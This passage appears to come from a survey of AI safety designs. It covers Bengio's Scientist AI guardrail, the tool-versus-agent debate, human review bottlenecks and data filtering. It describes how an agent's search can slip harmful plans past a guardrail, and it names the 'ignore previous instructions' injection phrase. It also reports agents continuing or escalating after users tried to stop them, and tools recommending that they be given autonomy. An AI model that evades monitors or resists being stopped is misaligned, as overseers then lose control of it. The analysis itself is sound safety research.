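The central rule for training is that nothing may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. The rule covers more than reinforcement learning. For example, it forbids developers from releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true more often, because a version could win by influencing events. Developers may add the actual outcomes to the data for a later training run, where they count as ordinary evidence.

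The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Its training score depends on whether a forecast agrees with the posterior, not on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule, called consequence-invariance. The prior does not distinguish between some future events, such as heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor the same as its counterpart with those events swapped.

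In their example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and forecasts are self-fulfilling. If the Predictor gives an upward move a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, the move then has exactly that probability. A Predictor could drive the number towards 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. But up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

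*Q*(up | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(up | −*z*),

where *z* is the current number. If it forecasts 3/4 at −3, it has to forecast 1/4 at 3, which pushes the number away from 5.

The paper acknowledges that the same Predictor could still drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper doesn't analyse. The paper also requires symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors, and it says that compliance is difficult to check from the outside.

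### One question from start to finish

Suppose a product tester asks whether Company X's battery will catch fire in tomorrow's heat test. The system would handle the question like this:

1. The training data already include the company's claim that the battery is safe, marked as a claim, and laboratory measurements of similar batteries, marked as observations.
2. The Predictor receives a description of the battery and the test as *x*, and the statement that the battery will catch fire as *y*. It could answer immediately.
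3. For a more careful answer, the Explainer proposes the statement that a layer inside the battery melts below the test temperature. The Predictor gives this a probability of 10%. It puts the chance of fire at 60% if the layer melts and 2% if it doesn't, so the combined answer is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%.
4. The scaffold checks whether releasing the answer would change it. It would not, because the battery burns or doesn't whatever the tester has read.
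5. A guardrail, which is the Predictor again, compares the risk of harm if the system answers with the risk if it stays silent.
6. The tester receives the 7.8%, along with the statement about the layer as an explanation.

For the fifth step, the designers specify a harmful event *H*, such as serious injury to a member of the public. The guardrail calculates

Δ = max(0, logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold)),

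where logit *p* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), also called the log-odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. Telling the tester about the fire risk probably makes injury less likely, so Δ is zero and the answer goes out. Suppose someone else asks how to make the battery explode in a cargo hold, and answering would raise the risk of *H* from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Then Δ is about 1.1, and a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer.

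Because Δ is a change in log-odds, the guardrail can release an answer that adds more risk than one it withholds. If the risk is already 30% and an answer would raise it to 40%, Δ is only 0.44, so the same guardrail releases the answer, even though it adds 500 times as much risk as the one it withheld. The method also treats withholding an answer as the cautious option, which is wrong when, for example, a doctor needs an answer about an overdose. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

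### The safety bound

The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor underestimates their harm. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, over the whole period of deployment, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit *A*_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The ideal posterior *P*ₙ is the judge of this. The authors then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, the value of *J*, so that the Predictors in one band are about equally far from the ideal. For any training step *t*,

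Pr(the Predictor at step *t* is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies any band's dangerous fraction. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of those fractions, so it can't exceed that product either.

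If one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, calls the chance of a dangerous result "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. These conditions include both factors being small enough. The paper argues for this informally but does not prove it for any particular harm.

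### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with *H* as severe harm to 100 users. They suppose this would take about 100 manipulative messages to each user, all of which the guardrail would have to pass as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is

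(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

This calculation depends almost entirely on errors being independent. But the same network produces every answer, so a single defect can cause thousands of similar errors. If one Predictor in a hundred can't recognise a slow form of emotional manipulation, that Predictor might approve all 10,000 messages. The paper calls its figures illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because *R*_shell is the true fraction, whatever it is. The theorem therefore still holds when errors are correlated, but the size of *R*_shell remains unknown.

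An appendix offers a more careful estimate. In a band *B*, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most

exp( *K*_train + *K*_init + log *N* − *d*Ψ ).

*N* is the number of error patterns that would lead to *H*. *K*_init measures how far random initialisation favours those patterns, and *K*_train how far training does. The dimension *d* is roughly the number of questions one could ask, and Ψ is the rate at which the dangerous fraction shrinks as *d* grows. The authors expect the positive terms to depend on the number of errors the harm requires, perhaps thousands, whereas *d* is astronomically large. But they acknowledge that this advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that *J* barely penalises. A shared blind spot could be one such case, since it might barely reduce average accuracy and make Ψ close to zero.

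Measuring *R*_shell directly looks hopeless for the loss bands that matter, because it describes random networks that predict about as well as a trained one, and hardly any random network does. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that they are rare, though the search could not establish that claim even if it found none.

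### Does training favour them?

The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training does not reward causing *H*, so it does not directly favor the few Predictors that would cause it. Any increase in their share would have to be accidental. Reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks this protection because it can reward the harmful strategy itself.

A sceptic could answer that goals might appear without being rewarded. To predict scheming people, a network has to represent schemes, and some part of it could begin to use that ability for its own ends. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a process would still have to distort the guardrail's estimates in a coordinated way, which increases the loss. They suggest testing whether training signals, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous among those with similar losses. If the signals do predict this, *C*_bad could be large.

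A related worry is that the network may have knowledge it never reports. Researchers call the problem of getting at this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because its statements feed into the answer, so a false explanation should make some of the probabilities inconsistent. But the network might also hold beliefs that it can't express as statements, and the paper describes its solution to this problem as only partial.

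The ideal posterior could also be dangerous. Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, and his colleagues had earlier argued that even an ideal predictor of human behaviour can't rule out simple hypotheses under which people suddenly turn ruthless. A posterior over the whole world could likewise include the hypothesis that a hidden malicious agent produced some of the data. The 2026 paper replies that modelling an agent is different from being one, and that people could discover such a hypothesis by asking for explanations. Giving the hypothesis weight would also make the guardrail more cautious, because harm would look more likely. This reply works only if nobody builds the Predictor into a reward-seeking agent like the one in the earlier argument.

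### What else the argument needs, and what it leaves out

Even if the posterior is perfect, a guardrail that checks each answer separately does not guarantee that the system is safe. Suppose each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of *H*. Each increase is well below a threshold of 0.5, but together they multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into roughly 2%. The paper therefore assumes that the total increase stays within *A*_safe, and suggests that developers could give the system a fixed risk budget to divide among its answers.

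The argument also requires a broad prior and data that nobody selected to steer the result. Training must give enough weight to questions about harm. *H* must also be something that one unlucky mistake can't cause, because the case for rarity depends on coordination.

Bengio and colleagues leave several hazards out of scope. One is honest error, where the Predictor underestimates a risk because it lacks data or computing power. All the guarantees compare the system with the posterior, which won't reveal a danger if the evidence doesn't. Another is misuse. For example, an accurate answer about which change would make a virus spread faster is dangerous because it is accurate. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a similar problem, in which advice to someone who appears to be defending themselves may contain enough information to sabotage the other side. The guardrail may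 catch some of these requests, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The paper also does not address deliberately misleading questions, though it gives reasons for some optimism. If a web page contains the text "ignore previous instructions", contextualisation records that someone wrote those words, and the Predictor has no reason to follow them. The paper leaves groups of interacting Predictors to future work.

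The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the rarity argument. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is too. But this holds only in the limit, which no real network reaches.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. The 2025 proposal suggests avoiding such effects by asking what would happen in an imaginary world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. This removes any opportunity for the AI to steer events through its forecast, but it makes the answer less useful when the forecast matters most, because the answer leaves out how customers will react to reading it.

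The 2026 paper treats releasing an answer as an action with its own effects. The scaffold looks for an answer *q* that remains correct after release:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where "do" marks something the system makes happen, as opposed to something it observes. Suppose the bank has a 2% chance of failure if the system announces 2%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. The scaffold has to choose by a written rule that people can audit, for example by preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

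Sometimes no announced probability is correct. Suppose a traffic jam has an 80% chance of happening, but drivers avoid the road if the announced chance is above 50%, which lowers the actual chance to 10%. The scaffold can at best announce the number closest to the resulting probability. That number is 50%, and the chance of a jam is then 80%.

Choosing between two accurate forecasts means choosing between two futures, so the system does steer the world here. Bengio and colleagues accept this, provided that the rule for choosing is visible and outside the network. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) goes further and proposes a fixed mathematical rule that leaves no discretion and favours no outcome. For guardrails, it suggests using a range of harm estimates, with the system acting, declining or referring the decision to someone else depending on the upper end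 of the range. A rule that favours no outcome is easier to audit, but under it the system could not deliberately announce 2% to save the bank.

### Theory and demonstrated performance

In principle, a Predictor is no less capable than a language model. Asking it for the probability of each possible next word in a text gives the same kind of distribution that a language model produces. A Predictor that learned its task well enough would therefore contain a base model's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues present this as an engineering requirement and say they have not verified that current training methods can meet it.

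They report no implementation or benchmark results. Their accuracy claims apply "with enough data and computation", and they leave the corrections for finite amounts to future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. The size of the alignment tax is therefore unknown, because there is no measured performance yet to compare with a conventional model's.

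Some of the tax is still predictable. For the full design, developers would have to pay to train a model from scratch, because existing language models have already learned by imitation. They would also need to contextualise the data first and run the Predictor several times for each careful answer. The paper suggests a cheaper experiment, which is to train an existing language model further with the Predictor's objective and contextualised data. That could show whether the method improves honesty or reasoning, but it would not test the safety argument for a network trained from scratch.

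The Predictor may be good enough for a research group if it ranks hypotheses better than the group's own members do. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio sets a higher standard for a guardrail, which must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That standard rises as the agents improve. He says LawZero wants to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI laboratories will pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

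*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues against this plan, first because a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. That rules out a guarantee of safety, but a guardrail that stops most harmful actions may still be worth having. The paper also argues that if the Scientist AI is equally capable at a similar cost, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One possible reason is that an agent trained on outcomes may have learned how to get things done quickly, while the Predictor can only estimate how likely a given step is to work. If so, there are some tasks where the Predictor can supervise the hazardous system but can't replace it.

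### Building an agent from a predictor

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that competitive AI has to act, because a useful system must search for information, run simulations and adapt to what it finds, and one that can't may lose to one that can. They reply that the complete system can do all of this while the Predictor remains without goals. The scaffold makes the searches and calls the tools according to rules that people can read. The results go through contextualisation and then enter the Predictor as context for the current question. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effects in the world.

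This explains where the agency would go, but not whether the resulting system would perform as well as agents trained on outcomes. Rules written by hand may be too clumsy for long tasks. According to the paper, training the Predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

It takes very little code to turn a good Predictor into an agent with much wider aims. For a goal *G*, the scaffold lists possible actions, asks the Predictor for

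*Q*(*G* | situation, do(*a*))

for each action *a*, carries out the action with the highest probability, and repeats the process from the new situation. The Predictor never wants *G*. It answers each question honestly, and the loop pursues the goal. Alternatively, the scaffold could ask what a ruthless executive would write next and then carry out the instructions. In that case, the human drives that contextualisation kept out of the Predictor's own answers come back through the question.

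Even without such a loop, there is little difference between a predictor and an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that an oracle whose answers affect a persistent world is already an agent, though a weaker and slower one that can act only through text. It also predicts that practical pressure will push developers towards building more autonomous systems.

Bengio and colleagues state that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't, and that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. They require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, but leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work. An agent whose goal appears in readable code is probably safer than one whose goal is hidden in its weights, because people can inspect and change the goal. But the agent can still pursue a badly chosen goal, and people can't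 tell from reading the goal which actions the search will find.

Search also weakens the argument that harmful errors are rare, because that argument assumes that nothing is searching for the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand by chance. An agent that keeps proposing different plans will probably get a harmful one past it eventually, just as best-of-*n* selection finds the unsafe responses that an imperfect filter lets through. The Predictor's errors don't have to be coordinated, because the agent's search selects them. *AI Safety* therefore treats the Predictor as one layer of protection. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the paper says that independent checks and operational controls should apply in addition to the Predictor's estimate of the risk.

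Developers would therefore have to test the complete system. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, from evidence it describes as preliminary, that a language model's answers may reveal little about an agent built on it, since the agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs, interacts with its surroundings and processes information differently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an earlier study of 750 tasks for agents in physical or simulated environments, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. These findings concern ordinary language models. The behavior of a Predictor trained as Bengio proposes might carry over better to an agent built on it, but no one has yet built such a Predictor.

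## Advice with human approval compared with autonomous action

The loop that turns a predictor into an agent carries out whichever action gets the highest score. A developer can instead have a person read the recommendation and decide whether to act on it. The model giving the advice can be as capable as any other, so whether advice is an adequate substitute for autonomous action depends on how much is lost by waiting for approval and how many errors the person catches.

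### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post explaining why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend donations to the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and tricking them would not serve the program's purpose.

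Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve a target, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the likely consequences and other good options. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating from acting, so he expected that even a very general AI could run as a tool. He thought such a tool might help people work out how to build safe agents.

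Some critics had told him that a tool would have to act anyway because it needs to collect data. He replied that the tool could work with the data it has and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Developers could gradually drop human review of particular steps once those steps clearly worked as intended.

That last concession describes how a tool can gradually become an agent. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator says they do this routinely. They write a program that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, they let it act with as little human input as possible. Each step is reasonable by itself, but after enough of them, humans no longer approve the program's actions.

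Another commenter thought Google Maps was a misleading example, because a driver can tell whether directions make sense. The commenter expected most of the benefit of a very intelligent adviser to come from complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. Yudkowsky added that designing a safe tool is not much easier than designing a safe agent, because a mistake in the underlying mathematics would be about as bad in either. He didn't deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

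### The time that approval takes

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people will prefer agents because human approval is slow and because agents will become more intelligent than tools. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need to be assessed separately.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If approval takes a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes

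1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes and 12 of them go to human approval, so that *h* is 0.2. If everything else becomes instantaneous, the task still takes 12 minutes, so the gain is at most fivefold.

| Speed of everything else | Time with approval | Time without approval | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.25 times |
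| 10 times faster | 16.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 12.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 26 times |

The approval step costs the same 12 minutes in every row, but the reward for dropping it grows as the AI improves.

Gwern gives the example of a high-frequency trading system in which a person accounts for half the delay in each decision. Speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed, a crippling limit against rivals that trade without human involvement. People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

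The formula describes one task at a time. Agents can work on other tasks while a reviewer checks the first, but at 12 minutes each, one reviewer can approve only five tasks an hour, however many agents there are. To get past that limit, a company can hire more reviewers, check only a sample, or spend less time reviewing each task. It can also have reviewers approve larger pieces of work, but this has the drawback seen in the GPT-5 laboratory, where each signature would have covered about 6,000 mixtures.

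### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's claim about intelligence starts from the fact that a system learns very little from most data, because it already predicts them well. A system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations can concentrate on what it has not yet learned.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, at which a compound breaks down. Testing at random temperatures, the chemist would need on the order of a thousand tests to find it to within a degree. If the chemist always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

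This is a large advantage, but a tool can have it too. It could recommend each midpoint and the chemist could approve the ten tests, which is what Karnofsky had in mind. The tool does worse when there are too many choices, or they come too quickly, for a person to approve each one. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip an object. Random movements almost never end in a successful grip, so a fixed collection of them contains almost nothing to learn from. An arm that chooses its own movements can try the best one so far, see what happens, and adjust, but nobody could approve every attempt.

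Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting moves from human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. However, the self-play was simulated, so bad moves harmed nobody, and the finished program could still have been used to suggest moves to a person.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Karnofsky counts any system as a tool if it displays its choice and leaves the action to someone else. Gwern also requires that a tool learn without reinforcement learning, which rules out self-play. He counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to process as a kind of action, although it has no outward effect for anyone to approve. The argument about intelligence is therefore strong against a system that never learned by trial and error, such as Scientist AI, but weak against a model that was trained as an agent and now gives advice. Such a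 model may have learned to hack its rewards, so its advice would need to be checked for reward hacking as well as ordinary mistakes.

### Tools that recommend becoming agents

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool AI might recommend that it be allowed to act on its own. A good plan makes the best use of available resources, including the AI, so for almost any goal the best plan could be to let the AI pursue it directly. Suppose a hospital asks for the cheapest way to shorten its waiting lists. A sensible answer might be to connect the AI to the appointment system and let it reschedule patients. The recommendation could also be less obvious, such as a plan that has staff consult the AI every few minutes and do what it advises.

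One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still turn it into an agent. Others complained that he had not defined where tools end and agents begin, and that guesses about undefined systems teach us little. He conceded that he could show the effect only in a toy setting and that the real question was how far it generalises.

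The argument requires only that the search include plans in which the tool acts, not that the tool want anything. Google Maps searches only for routes, so it will never propose such a plan, but a general model might. The hospital's managers can still refuse, provided they notice that the plan gives the software new powers and decide on that separately.

Nate Soares of MIRI makes a related argument about long tasks. Obstacles keep arising in long projects, so any system that completes one has to notice them, find a way around them and return to the same target. He calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which describes what a system does and makes no claim about its inner states. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. Soares adds that the target may differ from the one the developers intended, in which case their attempt to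 shut the system down is another obstacle.

If he is right, a tool that can manage a long project already has most of what makes an agent hazardous. Advice written at the start would soon be out of date, so the tool would have to keep advising its user on how to get back on target.

Critics reply that the persistence could come from the scaffold, the code that tells the model to plan, act and review. One predicted that AI would write novels with foreshadowing while staying about as tool-like as GPT-4, and that most agency would come from the scaffold. A defender of Soares answered that nobody can yet define "tool-like" well enough to settle such a bet. Under one proposed definition, a system is tool-like if it has no preferences about the world beyond its current task. A calculator passes this test, but a trading program that contains the calculator may not, so the result depends on what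 counts as the system. Another proposal is to ask researchers how strongly a system seems to want things and to leave unclear cases undecided.

A narrower measure would be enough to judge human approval. Testers could refuse a system's request and record how often it looks for another way to the same result. Agents already do something like this in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects incidents in which people and agents failed to work together, including 42 in which a person failed to stop an agent. In 25 of these, the agent continued or escalated after the user pushed back, and in 17 it kept going after the user tried to intervene or interrupt. Because the collection includes only failures, it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

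### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose code reviewers ran short of time. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

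The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues estimate that it multiplied pull requests by about 1.46, based on comparing each developer before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers in the same months. They consider the company close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

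The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

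Both the number of pull requests and the share that received no human review tripled, which implies that roughly nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer did about as much careful reading as before, and most of the extra code got only an automated check or an approval without comment. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

It is less clear whether this did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the author of an AI-written change was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been preventing fewer errors than people assumed, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. He et al. say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A company could test which explanation is right by assigning changes at random to human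 or automated review and counting the defects a year later.

Where people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer than they did on other changes of similar size by the same developer. The 12 minutes in the earlier example may therefore grow as AI does more of the work.

### How many errors people catch

Waiting for human approval is only worthwhile if the person notices mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by asking people to approve dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The rate for people fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

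People seem to oversee an AI better when they approve whole plans rather than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people read the plans but approve individual requests without reading them, though plans may also deserve rejection more often. In ordinary use, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in which the classifier decided. Users mostly chose between these modes themselves, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

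Lapses in attention are hard to correct because people often don't notice them. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users recalled times when they had paid less attention to an AI's work, but often they had not noticed it as it happened. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watch an agent more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. One said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose, because the user becomes "more of a maintainer of AI".

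Human involvement can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three earlier systems in which people who could review and steer an agent got better results than the agent working alone. A further study found the same improvement, but with simulated users the tasks took more steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate their visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, human supervision made the manipulation less likely to work. It also created new problems, since supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

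In laboratory work, the person may be one checker among several. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced errors in three experiments that one person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught errors introduced by someone else in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The agents caught most of the rest, and the person made only one of the fixes. These percentages include only errors that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how many were missed.

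People seem most useful for noticing omissions and unsupported conclusions. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers selected the papers and a model wrote the review. The review looked competent at first, but the researchers later found that it left out eleven of the assigned papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two research projects, except for one software bug that the researchers patched. A human expert criticised one of the resulting papers for drawing a broad conclusion from limited experiments.

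Automated reviewers could relieve the shortage of human attention, but they tend to notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's criticisms. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, while replacing all of them would reduce it a lot.

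### Gwern's forecast so far

Gwern predicted that people would systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. Regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents, but the pressure to adopt them would always remain. Most of the research cited in Gwern's essay appeared between 2015 and 2018, when few people used agents for everyday work.

In programming, the forecast has held up well. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Users also become more willing to drop approval as they gain experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier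 the default in place of manual approval for most individual and team users. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) attributes this to the bottleneck that a person reviewing every command creates once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, as Gwern would have expected.

Agents have improved enough to make autonomous action attractive. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's coding agent doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks that the company's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the five runs described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose a research question and drafted a paper in 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. They received no advice on the research and never asked for permission. In three runs, the agent extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds because it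 mistook an old message for a new one.

There is less evidence outside programming. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic found in early 2026 that about 73% of its models' uses of outside tools appeared to have a person in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About half of all the uses were in software engineering. A person in the loop may approve requests without reading them, so the share with real supervision is probably lower than 73%. But Anthropic kept manual approval as the default for large companies, which fits Gwern's expectation that fear of rare disasters would slow adoption.

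The claim that tools would be less intelligent remains mostly untested, because the leading companies don't train separate tools. They train one model, partly on outcomes, and let the user decide whether it must ask before acting. Karnofsky was therefore right that calculating and acting can be separated, though many users have turned approval off.

### Where advice is enough

The formula for the speed limit gives a rough estimate of how much human approval slows a task. If approval takes a share *h* of the time a task now needs, dropping it makes the task 1/(1 − *h*) times faster. Suppose biologists spend three hours choosing drug candidates from a ranked list and three weeks testing them. Approval then takes about 0.6% of the time, so an agent that chose the candidates itself would save almost no time. Advice provides most of the benefit of autonomous action in work like this, where decisions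 are few, a specialist can judge them, and other steps take most of the time.

Several studies have found large gains from advice in office work:

- In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators who set the rules for who may log in to an organisation's systems were 48% more accurate on average with an AI's suggestions, and 43% faster at equal accuracy.
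- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers cases that a court decides after the defendant fails to respond. People who checked the legal requirements with an assistant were 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster.
- *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that AI cut the time to draft applications for permission to test new drugs by about 97%, with human experts still revising the drafts.

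These studies compare advice with people working alone or with conventional drafting, so they show that advice is useful, but not that it matches an autonomous agent. The last figure also applies only to drafting. If drafting used to take half of the total time, a 97% cut would make completing the whole application a little less than twice as fast.

Waiting for human approval removes the value of an AI's advice when the right action depends on information that goes out of date within seconds, such as a share price, a gap in traffic or the state of an ongoing cyberattack. Approval in these cases either comes too late or is given too quickly to involve any thought. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also describes incidents in which agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could react, so a person watching an agent may be no more able to intervene than someone who is absent.

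Much programming lies between these extremes. The user can approve a plan, let the agent carry it out, and inspect the result. This takes two decisions, where command-by-command approval might take hundreds. It loses little speed and requires attention where people seem most willing to give it. But a sound plan can still produce a bad program. In one of the collected incidents, an agent at Lovable, a service that builds applications, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A person who approved the plan would have seen only that the application would have a login check.

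## Narrow systems and models with hazardous knowledge removed

Developers can limit a system's abilities as well as require human approval for their use. They can build a system for one kind of work or keep hazardous subjects out of a broad model's training. Both approaches make the system somewhat less general.

### Why breadth adds both hazard and capability

A more general AI system can be more hazardous because its skills can be combined. A system with 10 skills has 45 possible pairs of skills, and one with 100 has 4,950, not counting larger combinations. Testers can examine each skill, but there are too many combinations to try them all. For example, a model that can write persuasive emails and find flaws in software might be able to break into a company, and testing either skill alone would not reveal this.

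Developers also can't always tell what a broad model has learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on English documents. Only a few contained a little French, but researchers could still get basic French out of the model.

But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that general-purpose models are useful precisely because they develop a wide range of knowledge and capabilities. Part of the benefit is transfer, where learning one subject improves performance on another.

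How much knowledge of one subject helps with another depends on the subjects. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Leaving out viral proteins changed the prediction error on other proteins by no more than 0.008 nats, while the error on viral proteins rose by about 0.4 nats in a model with 650 million parameters. Knowledge of viral proteins therefore hardly helped with other proteins, but knowledge of other proteins helped more with viral ones. As the filtered models grew, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' predictions did. A developer could therefore leave out viral proteins with little effect on other work, but doing so did not remove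 all of the models' ability to make predictions about them.

### Many services in place of one agent

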